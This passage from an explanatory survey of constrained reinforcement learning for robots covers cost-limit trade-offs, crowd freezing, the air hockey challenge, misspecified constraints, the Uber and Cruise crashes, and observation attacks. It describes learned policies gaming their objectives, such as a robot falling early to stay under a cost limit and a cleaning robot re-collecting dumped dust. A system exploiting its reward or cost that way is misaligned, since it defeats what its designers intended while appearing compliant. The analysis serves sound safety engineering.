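Magliano and colleagues also varied the margin at which the robot starts to slow down. Wider margins did little harm to performance with directional constraints, and at the tested settings the new version offered a better trade-off than the original. An engineer who is unsure of the model can therefore use a wider margin.

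### Low cost from robots that don't finish

A robot can often avoid collisions by standing still, so a low cost means little unless the robot also does its task. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) reports that two earlier methods reduced cost by 91 per cent in one test but kept only 14 and 20 per cent of the baseline's reward. When *SB-TRPO* (2025) compares methods at a cost limit of zero, it counts a method as having the best cost only if its reward is positive, and the best reward only if at least half of its runs are safe.

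Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, study tasks in which a robot must reach a target without entering an unsafe area. Their method, RAPCPO, minimises a cost while keeping the probability of reaching the target safely above a chosen value $p$. This cost measures effort or energy, not harm. In the PointGoal task, for example, it grows with the square of the robot's commands.

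The share of successful runs can be calculated from the average costs reported for successful runs, failed runs and all runs. For Sauté, a method that gives the policy the remaining cost limit as an input, these averages in PointGoal are 60.97, 81.77 and 73.58, so the share of successes is $(81.77-73.58)/(81.77-60.97)\approx0.39$. The same calculation for the other methods gives the table below. The last column is the cost per run divided by the share of successes.

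| Method in PointGoal | Cost per run | Successful runs | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPCPO | 61.5 | 79% | 78 |
| Sauté | 73.6 | 39% | 187 |
| CPPO, which limits the CVaR of cost | 97.4 | 45% | 218 |
| RC-PPO, an earlier reach-avoid method | 108.3 | 76% | 143 |
| RESPO, which limits expected cost | 132.6 | 80% | 165 |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 236.2 | 72% | 330 |

Sauté has the second-lowest cost per run but only the fourth-lowest cost per success. Pan and colleagues explain that Sauté and CPPO often save effort by staying in safe places without finishing the task. Both enforce their limits very strictly, which works when only a few states are costly, but here every movement adds to the cost.

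The set-up may also have encouraged this behaviour. Pan and colleagues set the competing methods' cost limit at RAPCPO's average cost. A method that couldn't finish the task within that limit could get closer to it by moving less.

They also varied $p$ for a one-legged hopping robot with random errors in its commands. At $p=0$ the robot hardly moved, used almost no energy and rarely reached the target. Values from 0.1 to 0.7 gave high success rates with moderate energy use. From 0.8 upwards, energy use rose sharply and the success rate barely improved. A designer who saw only the results at 0.9 would conclude that high success rates require more energy than they do.

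### Robots that freeze in crowds

A mobile robot in a crowd can also stop because its planner calculates that every gap could close before the robot gets there. Suppose two people are 2 m apart and the robot would take two seconds to reach the gap between them. If the planner allows for each person moving towards the other at 0.5 m/s, the gap could be closed when the robot arrives. The same calculation rules out every other gap, so the robot stays where it is. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. *TASC* (2026) explains that such a planner ignores how people make room for the robot, so it judges every way through a dense crowd unsafe.

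A planner can instead assume that people will help avoid collisions. ORCA, a standard method, assumes that each party does half of the avoiding. This keeps the robot moving, but safety then depends on people doing their half, which someone looking at a phone may not do.

Freezing is still an active research problem. *HiCrowd* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a key issue and reduces it by having the robot follow people who are going its way. A learned policy picks a point to follow within a suitable group, and a short-horizon planner steers towards it while avoiding collisions. The robot can use the space the group opens up, so it doesn't have to predict who will step aside. In simulations based on real and artificial crowds, the robot froze less and moved more safely and efficiently than with the alternative methods.

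Simulators make it hard to measure how much performance a robot loses by freezing among real people. In CrowdNav++, a common benchmark, 20 simulated people walk around a 12 m square and avoid each other but don't react to the robot. *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) notes that a robot therefore can't succeed by forcing people aside. But the simulated people also never make way out of politeness, so the benchmark may overstate how often a careful robot has to wait. Zhu and colleagues tested their method both with recorded people, who can't react, and with simulated people who do.

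Crowd density also matters, since a robot that moves smoothly among 10 people could freeze among 20. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) points out that many demonstrations in dense crowds don't report controlled densities or test denser crowds than those used in development.

### Scoring safety and goals in air hockey

The Robot Air Hockey Challenge, held at the NeurIPS conference in 2023, measured safety and performance for very different designs on the same task. Teams programmed a simulated seven-joint KUKA arm. Liu, Günster and colleagues (2024), in *A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge*, describe how the organisers gave penalty points for each ten-second stretch of play with a violation:

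- 3 points if the mallet left the table area or the correct height
- 2 points if a joint exceeded its range
- 1 point if a joint moved too fast
- 0.5 to 2 points if the program took longer than 0.02 s to choose a command.

In the qualifying round, each entry played 1,000 such stretches of each of three tasks: hitting the puck into the goal, defending, and moving the puck into position for a shot. Entries with up to 500 penalty points counted as "deployable", those with up to 1,500 as "improvable", and those with more as "non-deployable". An entry could therefore leave the table area in 166 of 1,000 stretches and still count as deployable. The table shows the penalty for each entry's worst task. The score is a weighted average of the success rates.

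| Entry | Hit | Defend | Prepare | Score | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AiRLIHockey | 54.9% | 84.5% | 90.3% | 73.8 | 327.5 |
| Air-HocKIT | 52.2% | 79.0% | 68.6% | 66.2 | 341 |
| RL3_polimi | 22.7% | 61.6% | 36.2% | 41.0 | 920 |
| SpaceR | 14.4% | 47.8% | 47.8% | 34.4 | 221 |
| Organisers' ATACOM baseline | 18.4% | 36.1% | 30.1% | 27.8 | 33 |
| Entry with no penalties | 0% | 19.5% | 8.3% | 9.5 | 0 |

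The entry with no penalties never scored a goal in the hitting task. The ATACOM baseline was the only one that combined reasonable play with few violations, and its score was less than 40 per cent of the winner's. We can't tell from the table how much of that gap, if any, was due to safety, because the winner also had a much better way of choosing its shots.

AiRLIHockey relied mainly on planning. It learned a model of how the puck moves and bounces, calculated good shots in advance and trained a network to reproduce them quickly. During play, a planner found a fast mallet movement that respected the limits. Air-HocKIT used five policies trained by reinforcement learning, with hand-written rules to switch between them. SpaceR trained one policy for the whole game by having it play against earlier versions of itself. The policy chose only where to move the mallet on the table, and a conventional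 calculation converted this into joint movements that kept the mallet at the right height.

For defending, RL3_polimi used a policy with ATACOM, which received just 1.5 penalty points and had the third-highest success rate, 61.6 per cent. For hitting, the team used an optimiser that penalised violations to tune hand-written rules, and received 920 penalty points. Small changes in the rules' settings could greatly increase the violations. The two tasks differ in difficulty, so this isn't a clean comparison of the approaches, but the organisers also concluded that penalty-based methods can fail badly in situations unlike those in training.

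In the tournament, a team with too many violations could lose a match it had won on goals. Air-HocKIT outscored AJoy 57 to 2 in the first round but lost because it had 238.5 penalty points, above the limit of 135 for a 15-minute game. AJoy won five matches over the two rounds while scoring 10 goals and conceding 357.

Air-HocKIT then corrected a fault in its program that had caused its earlier violations without helping it play. Its average penalty fell from 271 points per match to 12, and it lost only to AiRLIHockey in the second round. It beat AJoy by 94 to 1 and SpaceR by 23 to 4, compared with 24 to 8 before. Its opponents had also changed their programs, but there is no sign that removing 96 per cent of the penalties made Air-HocKIT play worse.

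The organisers later ran the top three entries on two real arms, where all three played considerably worse than in simulation. Delays of about 40 ms could make movements that had been reasonable in the simulator unsafe, so the organisers added a layer that checked each command and corrected small errors in the mallet's height. The entries then completed two full games.

### When constraints improve performance

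A constraint can help training find a better policy, even though it can't raise the best possible reward. *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (Theile, Dirnberger and colleagues, 2024) first trains a network to generate every action that a model of the constraints considers feasible. A second policy then learns the task by choosing only among these actions, so it doesn't practice movements that would fail. In simulated tests with an arm among obstacles and a vehicle that can't turn sharply, this method outperformed Lagrangian methods and an approach that moves each unsafe action to a nearby safe one. The advantage was greatest when the model of the constraints was only approximate. Magliano and colleagues found a stronger effect in air hockey, where the standard algorithm couldn't learn to control the seven-joint arm without information about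 the constraints.

Constraints can also replace reward terms that are hard to balance. This saved rounds of tuning in Kim and colleagues' example and helped Chane-Sane and colleagues' four-legged robot clear more obstacles.

The reward may also leave out the time lost to shutdowns. Suppose an arm earns a reward of 10 per run, but 5 runs in 100 end in an emergency shutdown, and each restart takes as long as 20 runs. The restarts double the total time, so the arm averages only 5 in the time of one run. A constrained arm that earns 9 per run and never shuts down gets far more done. On a real Kinova arm, the filter that Muraccioli and colleagues tested prevented a shutdown of this kind.

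### What does a claim of no violations mean?

Suppose a robot completes $n$ independent runs without a violation. If the true probability of a violation is $p$ per run, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

| Runs without a violation | 95% upper bound per run |
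|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% |

Even a violation rate of 0.06 per cent can be high for a robot that works all day. The lunar robot's 5,000 simulated runs lasted ten seconds each, so a rate at the upper bound would mean a violation about every four and a half hours. To show with the same confidence that a robot hurts someone at most once in 20,000 hours, testers would need about 60,000 hours without an injury, or nearly seven years of continuous operation.

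The bound assumes that each run is an independent sample of the situations in which the robot will work. If a test repeats the same ten starting positions 500 times each, the 5,000 runs provide little evidence about any other position. The bound also doesn't apply to untested conditions, such as a new floor, a heavier load or a different crowd.

The sample size also depends on whether the claim is about one policy or the method that produced it. If five training runs each produce a policy with no violations in 1,000 tests, there are 5,000 safe tests but only five samples of the training method. The same formula with $n=5$ then gives an upper bound of 45 per cent on how often the method produces an unsafe policy.

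## What goes wrong when the constraint is misspecified?

A constraint is misspecified if a robot can satisfy it while the harm it was meant to prevent still occurs, or if it forbids something harmless. In the first case, a robot can complete 5,000 runs without a violation and still hurt people, because the violation count includes only events that the constraint describes. Better training doesn't help, because it only makes the robot satisfy the wrong constraint more reliably.

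### Hazards missing from the cost

Training does not discourage a harm that adds nothing to the policy's cost. The filter that Muraccioli and colleagues tested had no constraint against falling, so a humanoid could fall without breaking any of its limits. Engineers can spot that kind of omission on video. An omission is harder to notice when the cost function is right but the robot trains on a learned model that leaves out the hazard.

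Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, train policies inside a world model that predicts both reward and cost. They set the Lagrange multiplier from the cost measured in real runs, so that errors in the model can't hide a violation. They also give a one-step problem that defeats this arrangement. The limit on cost is zero, and the policy has two actions:

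| Action | Reward | True cost | Cost predicted by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The model predicts no cost for the unsafe action because its data contained no example of the harm. Training chooses the action with the highest value of

$$\hat r(a)-\lambda\,\hat c(a),$$

where $\hat r$ and $\hat c$ are the predicted reward and cost and $\lambda$ is the multiplier. The safe action scores $0-0\lambda=0$ and the unsafe one scores $1-0\lambda=1$, so training picks the unsafe action whatever the multiplier is. Each real run then costs 1, which is 1 over the limit, and the multiplier rises by its step size $\alpha$. If it starts at zero, it reaches $k\alpha$ after $k$ rounds. It grows without bound, and the policy never changes.

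With the true cost, the unsafe action would score $1-\lambda$, and the policy would switch to the safe action once the multiplier $\lambda$ passed 1, which takes 11 rounds at a step size of 0.1. If the model predicted a cost of 0.01 instead of 1, the policy would switch once the multiplier passed 100, after about 1,000 rounds with a violation in each. Feedback from real runs can therefore make up for a cost that the model underestimates, though slowly, but not for a predicted cost of zero.

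Engineers can at least see from the rising multiplier that something is wrong. If the multiplier followed the *predicted* cost, as it does when SafeDreamer trains a policy in its world model, it would stay at zero and the training would look successful. The same happens if the real cost function also omits the hazard, because the measured costs are then zero too.

This example is purely mathematical, but milder errors of this kind appeared in experiments. In 17 of 18 training runs, Shmueli and Shperberg's model predicted less cost over short stretches than the real system produced. The shortfall was about a third both in a battle from the video game StarCraft and for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot. In the StarCraft battle, the model recognised costly states well, so the error came mainly from predicting the wrong next state. Setting the multiplier from measured cost reduced the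 average loss in that battle from 2.49 of the eight units to 2.05. That reduction is about as large as the variation between training runs, and both averages exceed the limit of zero losses.

The remedy is to include examples of the hazard in the training data, in the kinds of states that the policy visits. Recovery RL does this with recorded collisions. But someone has to think of the hazard first and then produce the examples without hurting anyone. The policy also changes during training and may reach states that the examples don't cover.

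### Measurements that stand in for harm

Engineers often can't measure a harm directly, so they constrain a measurable quantity that usually accompanies it. The robot can then learn behaviour that lowers that quantity without reducing the harm.

The energy limit for the BRUCE humanoid is based only on mechanical power, which is torque times speed. If an engineer used the same measure to stop motors from overheating, a knee motor holding 20 N·m without moving would register 0 W, while one turning at 2 rad/s with 5 N·m would register 10 W. But the heat in a motor's windings rises roughly with the square of its torque, so the motionless motor would heat up about sixteen times as fast. A strict limit on mechanical power could therefore favour a posture that burns out the motor.

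An engineer could check in advance that power and heat rise together in recordings of the robot walking, but that check covers only the recorded movements, and training explores new ones. It is safer to measure the harm itself on the trained robot, here with a temperature sensor, and to add a constraint if heat no longer rises with power. Engineers can't run the equivalent test for injuries to people, so they have to rely on force and pressure limits, which are themselves proxies for injury.

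### An average limit spent on one event

A limit on average cost allows a robot to cause severe harm if it does so rarely. Suppose the cost of a run is the energy of any collision, and the limit is an average of 1 joule per run. A 200 kg warehouse robot moving at 3 m/s has 900 J of kinetic energy. If it hits someone at that speed once in 1,000 runs and touches nobody in the other 999, the average is 0.9 J, which is within the limit.

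Shmueli and Shperberg prove that the long-run average cost meets the limit if their multiplier grows slowly enough, but they point out that this doesn't bound the number of runs that violate the limit. For example, in one of their tasks, two controllers share the joints of a simulated four-legged robot, which incurs a cost whenever it moves too fast. The limit is 25, and over three training runs the cost averaged 17.4 with a standard deviation of 15.1. The largest of three numbers is always at least $1/\sqrt3$ standard deviations above their average, so at least one of these runs had a cost of 26 or more, which is over the limit even though the average isn't.

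A constraint on the worst cases, such as a CVaR limit or a limit on the probability of a severe collision, describes the harm better, but the training runs must still include some severe collisions. If the warehouse robot has a severe collision once in 10,000 runs, a batch of 1,000 runs contains none about 90 per cent of the time. The estimated CVaR is then zero, as is the estimated average. Engineers can instead limit a more frequent event, such as moving fast near people, but that is also a proxy for harm.

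### Uber in Tempe: limits that conflict

In two investigated road accidents, rules that engineers had written to make the cars safer caused the wrong response because they did not fit the situation. The investigators did not report either accident as a failure of reinforcement learning.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel, killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The details come from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

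The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was moving at 44 mph (71 km/h). Over the next four seconds the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her previous positions, so it repeatedly predicted that she would stay where she was or move along her lane. It did not calculate that a collision was likely until 1.2 seconds before impact.

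Uber's engineers had defined an emergency as any situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³ (a limit on jerk). In an emergency, the software followed these rules:

1. Suppress braking for one second while the software checks the hazard and looks for another path, or the operator takes over. Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.
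2. If the car can still avoid the collision within the braking and jerk limits, brake as hard as they allow.
3. If it can't, sound an alarm and slow down gradually.

In Tempe, the one-second suppression period ended 0.2 seconds before impact. The software calculated that the collision was unavoidable and began a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman, when it was travelling at 39 mph.

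The limits on braking conflicted with the aim of avoiding a collision. If the car could not avoid a collision completely, the software did not brake hard to make it less severe. A filter with soft constraints would instead minimize the violation, which here would mean minimizing the impact speed.

The speeds that NTSB lists put the car about 22 m from the point of impact when suppression began. This gives a rough estimate of what each rule cost, ignoring the time the brakes need to respond:

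| Braking | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| As it happened | 39 mph |
| As hard as both limits allow, after the one-second delay | About 39 mph |
| As hard as both limits allow, without the delay | 31 to 35 mph |
| At 7 m/s² immediately, with no jerk limit | About 17 mph |

With jerk limited to 5 m/s³, the brakes take 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², longer than the car had left. The jerk limit therefore mattered more in this crash than the limit on braking force. Uber later changed the software to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking can't prevent a collision. On these figures, that change would have made almost no difference in Tempe if the delay and the jerk limit had stayed the same.

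The rules also depended on an attentive operator to step in, although the software gave no alert when it began to suppress braking. The operator was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. In its view, the braking design increased the risk of testing on public roads. It also found that Uber had removed a layer of protection by switching off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them.

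The general remedy for conflicting constraints is to rank them in advance, for example by putting harm to people above smooth driving, but the ranking can also be wrong. A car that brakes fully at every alarm may be hit from behind, and if 99 alarms in 100 are false, it makes 99 unnecessary emergency stops for each real one. Engineers therefore need to know how often the alarms are false, as well as which harm is worse.

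### Cruise in San Francisco: a rule in the wrong setting

A rule that makes sense in one setting can be harmful in another. For instance, constraints meant to give a four-legged robot a tidy walking style stopped it from climbing when they stayed active on obstacles. Similarly, moving out of traffic is usually sensible for a driverless car with a fault, but not when someone is under the car.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph. The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the crash for Cruise, which filed the results with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024).

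According to that analysis, the taxi's software based its response partly on where on the car the impact occurred. After a frontal collision, the taxi would make an emergency stop and stay there. After a side collision, which the software classified as less severe, the taxi would pull over to the outermost lane. The software located the impact using the last tracked position of the object the taxi had hit. Just before the collision, the lidar sensors detected only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact.

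The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map led the software to reject that position, so the taxi set off to complete an unnecessary manoeuvre.

This was partly a sensing error, since the rule would have kept the taxi still if the reading had been correct. But under the rule, one uncertain estimate was enough to let the taxi move after hitting a person. The software's failure to classify the woman correctly didn't affect which response it chose, because it treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person. The rule used the side of impact as a proxy for where she was after the collision, and in this case it didn't match her actual position.

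Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, criticises the idea behind the pull-over. Cruise designed the manoeuvre to reach a "minimal risk condition", an industry term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman explains that the term doesn't mean the lowest possible risk, and that safety is outside the stated scope of the document that defines it. A car can meet the definition by stopping at the kerb with a person trapped underneath.

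A rule meant for mechanical faults ended the dragging. The woman's body resisted the car's movement, and one wheel turned at a different rate from the others. The software classified this as a loss of driving ability and stopped the car without detecting that someone was there. Without that rule, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

The taxi's driving before the crash also shows a constraint that omitted a hazard. About 4.8 seconds before the taxi hit the woman, its software had predicted paths for her and the other car that could lead to a collision. It checked whether either path would cross its own, but not whether they would cross each other. Earlier, it had sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane, because it predicted she would be gone by the time it arrived. Speeding up satisfied a constraint on predicted collisions, but Koopman notes that California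 law requires drivers to take care and slow down or otherwise protect a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars. The *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, published by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes the fault as pulling over after a collision when that is not the right response. Krisher (2023) reported for the Associated Press that the updated software keeps the cars still in similar cases.

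This remedy is weak because the software must still recognise "similar cases". The old software also had a rule for staying still, but failed to recognise that it applied. A car that stays still after every impact avoids this problem, but it may block a fire engine or wait in the path of other traffic. Cruise's cars had already caused friction with the city by obstructing emergency crews.

Koopman argues that the taxi should have needed permission from a remote operator before it moved again. Operators connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. Waiting for them would have prevented the dragging if they had understood what they saw. Requiring permission would also make every such decision depend on a working connection and on what the cameras show.

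### Escaping the cost by ending the run

Most training adds up cost only while a run lasts. If a fall or crash ends the run, the robot incurs no further cost, so it can meet the cost limit by failing early.

Suppose a walking robot has two gaits, an episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the limit on total cost is 25. The fast gait earns a reward of 1 per step and overloads the knees, at a cost of 0.1 per step. The slow gait earns 0.2 and costs 0.02.

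| Behaviour | Total reward | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gait for the whole run | 1,000 | 100 |
| Slow gait for the whole run | 200 | 20 |
| Fast gait, then a fall at step 250 | 250 | 25 |

The robot can meet the limit either by protecting its knees or by dropping to the ground. The constraint does not distinguish between these behaviours, and the fall earns more reward.

Engineers can close this gap by assigning a cost to the steps that the robot skips when it falls. If each of the 750 missing steps costs 0.1, the total cost of the run that ends in a fall rises to 100, and the slow gait becomes the only acceptable choice. Shmueli and Shperberg use a similar rule in StarCraft. The cost of a battle is the number of units lost, and if enemies remain at the end, the surviving units count as lost too. A team therefore can't keep its cost low by hiding until time runs out.

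This penalty also has a gap, because it doesn't count the survivors if a unit dies on the last step. A team of eight that lost only that unit would have a cost of 1 instead of 8, even though the enemy was still on the field.

Even without such a gap, a cost imposed at the end may not influence the decisions that matter. When Shmueli and Shperberg fixed the multiplier at 5, the team avoided combat, won no battles and incurred the full cost of 8. Training settled on this strategy even though it was the worst available. One possible reason is that the policy was trained on imagined sequences of 14 steps, so it depended on a critic to predict a cost that came much later.

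The value training assigns to an ended run also matters for the reward. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step for energy use and has 100 steps left. If falling over ends the run with a score of 0 for the remaining steps, the robot avoids losing 100 points by falling. SOOPER avoids this problem because Wendl and colleagues assume rewards are never negative, and because the learner still receives the fallback policy's estimated reward when a simulated run ends in a takeover. If that estimate were too high, the learner could gain reward by provoking a takeover. If it is much too low, the learner will avoid the fallback policy even where using it would be best.

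### Does separating reward from cost prevent reward hacking?

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend. Wendl and colleagues claim that separating reward from cost in a CMDP prevents it, because a robot then can't exploit the reward function by behaving harmfully.

There is a good argument for part of this claim. Under a fixed penalty, a large enough reward can outweigh any amount of harm. The robot arm from earlier moves slowly with a penalty of 30 points per contact, because slow work scores better than fast work whenever the penalty is above 22.2. If a manager raises the reward for fast work from 10 to 20, that threshold rises to $14/0.18\approx77.8$, and the same penalty now makes the arm move fast in every run, with twice the permitted rate of contact. Under a constraint, the raise doesn't change the best policy, which still moves fast in 4 runs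 out of 9 and makes 0.10 contacts per run.

Keeping the cost separate from the reward protects people only from harms that the cost includes. Suppose a robot arm's cost counts the contacts its force sensor detects, and the sensor covers only the gripper. A faster movement that swings the elbow into someone would raise the reward and leave the cost at zero.

Separating cost from reward also creates a second number that training can exploit. The robot that falls at step 250 keeps its *cost* low in an unintended way, without misusing its reward. A tighter limit would make it fall sooner, unless it switched to a slower gait.

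Some reward hacking involves no safety cost. A cleaning robot that earns a point for each gram of dust it collects could empty its bin on the floor and collect the same dust again. The floor would be no cleaner, but the robot would break no limit on speed, force or distance. A CMDP does not solve this problem, so engineers still have to check what the reward measures as carefully as what the cost measures.

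## Why do deployed robots break constraints, and what happens then?

A robot can also break a constraint that its engineers specified correctly. Training and filters keep it within its limits only if the model matches the robot, the measurements are accurate and recent, and the surroundings resemble those the engineers planned for. Any of these conditions can stop holding after the last test.

### When the machine no longer matches its model

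A robot that brakes at 2 m/s² needs 1.0 m to stop from 2 m/s. If wear reduces its braking to 1.6 m/s², it needs 1.25 m. But its filter still allows full speed until the wall is 1.0 m away, so the robot hits the wall at about 0.9 m/s. A load that adds a quarter to the robot's mass has the same effect if the braking force stays the same.

Tests in simulation can't reveal such an error if the simulator and the filter share the same model. The filter that prevented every violation on a simulated H1 allowed 0.80 violations per second on the real robot, whose mass differed from the value in its description file. Real robots sometimes do better than their simulations, though. On the real BRUCE humanoid, the policy with an energy constraint used 26 per cent less power than in the Gazebo simulator, while the policy with an energy penalty used 24 per cent more. On Raibo, a four-legged robot, the joint-angle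 cost outdoors was about half its simulated value and the torque cost was twice its simulated value, though both were far below the limit. The Raibo comparison is less exact because the real robot ran a student policy on different ground.

Most hardware trials last minutes or hours, too short to measure wear. In factories, dust and reflections can impair a humanoid's sensing, and continuous operation requires durable parts and good heat management, according to Itacanotizie.it's *La Cina studia “100 standard” da applicare alla produzione di robot umanoidi* (2026). A policy trained with randomly varied friction and motor strength can tolerate some ageing, but only within the range its engineers chose.

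New hardware can fail too. In October 2026, a day after Unitree launched its H2-X humanoid, one fell while landing a sideways jump at a conference in Hangzhou, and its lower right leg came off at the joint. According to Lebanon24's *روبوت يستعرض مهاراته القتالية… فتُخلع ساقه أمام الجمهور!* (2026), which draws on the trade site TechNode, such a landing can send thousands of newtons through the leg, and correcting the robot's posture a few milliseconds late may overload the joint. Unitree had not commented, so this is only a possible explanation.

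### A gap measured 0.2 seconds late

Delay can defeat a filter even when everything else is correct. Take again the robot that starts 0.20 m from a boundary, with a filter that permits an approach speed of 5 per second times the gap. It always moves at the permitted speed and can change speed instantly, so without delay it would never reach the boundary. But now it measures the gap 0.2 s late, so its speed at time $t$ depends on where it was at $t-0.2$:

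$$\dot g(t)=-5\,g(t-0.2),$$

where $g$ is the true gap.

| Time | True gap | Gap the filter uses | Speed towards the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.20 m | 0.20 m | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.1 s | 0.10 m | 0.20 m | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.2 s | 0 | 0.20 m | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.3 s | −0.075 m | 0.10 m | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.4 s | −0.10 m | 0 | 0 |

For the first 0.2 s, the filter uses the starting gap of 0.20 m, so the robot travels at 1.0 m/s and reaches the boundary. Over the next 0.2 s, the measured gap and the speed both fall to zero. The speed averages 0.5 m/s, so the robot goes 0.10 m past the boundary. The measured gap then becomes negative, so the filter makes the robot back up, and it is inside again about 0.67 s after the start.

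An engineer can lower the rate constant. For an equation of this form, the robot never crosses the boundary if the rate constant times the delay is at most $1/e\approx0.37$. With a delay of 0.2 s, the rate constant can be at most 1.84 per second, so the permitted speed at 0.20 m falls from 1.0 to 0.37 m/s. With a delay of 40 ms, as on the real air-hockey arms, the original rate constant of 5 per second would be low enough.

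The filter could also estimate the present gap by subtracting the distance the robot has travelled since the measurement. This preserves the original speed if the robot measures its own movement accurately. It doesn't work as well when the boundary surrounds a person, who can walk 0.32 m in 0.2 s at 1.6 m/s and may change direction. The filter then has to subtract that distance too, in case the person walked towards the robot, and this slows the robot.

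### Small errors in what the robot observes

A policy that meets its constraint with perfect sensors may break it when observations are slightly wrong. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* that the optimal policies for many safe reinforcement learning problems are unsafe under carefully designed observation errors.

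An optimal policy often uses all the room its constraint allows. If the shortest route passes 5 cm from an obstacle and the robot misjudges its position by 6 cm, it can hit the obstacle. A policy that kept 20 cm away would earn less reward but tolerate the error.

Liu, Guo and colleagues designed two kinds of harmful observation error. One maximises the robot's cost. The other maximises its reward, which is also harmful because any policy that gets more reward than the best policy within the limit must break the limit. For the arm that works beside people, the best policy within the limit gets a reward of 7.78 with 0.10 contacts per run. If false observations led the arm to move fast in three runs out of four, its reward would rise to 9, but it would make 0.155 contacts per run. An operator who watched only the task results would think the arm had improved.

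Attacks designed for ordinary reinforcement learning don't always work against safe reinforcement learning, because they try to lower the reward. A robot that stops working may earn no reward but remain safe.

Ordinary sensor noise is usually less harmful than a designed error because random errors partly cancel out. Persistent errors, such as those from a badly calibrated camera, are therefore an important test. *TCRL* (2026) trains constrained policies against observation errors that are linked from one step to the next, and estimates the worst-case cost without building an attacker. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) reports that an attacker can interfere with a robot's observations without access to the controller's internal workings, so keeping a policy secret is not enough to protect it.

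Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, turn robustness itself into a constraint:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi^{\mathrm{wc}})\ge d.$$

Here $\pi^{\mathrm{wc}}$ is the same policy acting on the worst observations within a permitted error, and $d$ is the lowest acceptable reward. A Lagrange multiplier enforces this limit and replaces the fixed weight of earlier methods.

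They also bound how much reward these errors can cost:

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^{\mathrm{wc}})\ \le\ \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big],$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of the reward in one step, and $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$, between 0 and 1, measures how much the errors change the policy's action probabilities. With $R_{\max}=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the factor in front is 20,000. The two total rewards can't differ by more than 200, so the bound is useful only if the average change is below 0.01.

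This method protects the reward but not the separate cost that a safety constraint limits. An observation error that raises the reward by making the robot take more risks would satisfy the condition on $J(\pi^{\mathrm{wc}})$. For a robot near people, engineers would also need to limit the worst-case cost.

*Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) points out that the worst disturbance for the task may also differ from the worst one for safety. Suppose a headwind reduces a drone's reward by 5 points but causes no collisions, while a crosswind reduces it by 1 point and causes 0.15 collisions per run, above a limit of 0.10. The drone trains against the wind with the highest combined harm, which is the lost reward plus a multiplier times the collisions. With a multiplier of 20, the headwind scores 5 and the crosswind scores $1+20\times0.15=4$,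 so the drone trains against the headwind. It has no collisions there, so the multiplier falls and the drone never trains against the crosswind. Engineers can avoid this by searching separately for the wind that reduces reward the most and the wind that causes the most collisions.

A safety filter that uses the same sensors as the policy is subject to the same sensing errors. If the camera misses a glass door, neither the policy nor the filter can take the door into account. A safety margin can cover small errors in the measured distance to an obstacle, but not an obstacle that the camera never detects.

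### Situations that nobody tested

An unfamiliar starting posture alone made the Kinova arm's policy drive a joint past its limit. Homes contain many more unfamiliar situations. Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit, cited in Koetsier's *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (2026), lists children, pets, clutter, changing light and half-hidden objects. A polished demonstration shows what a robot can do in good conditions, but gives little evidence of how it will behave in rare or ambiguous ones.

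SOOPER measures uncertainty by how much the predictions of several networks differ. A large difference can indicate an unfamiliar situation, but networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. If that data came only from dry floors, they may all predict normal grip on a wet one.

### Detecting a violation and responding

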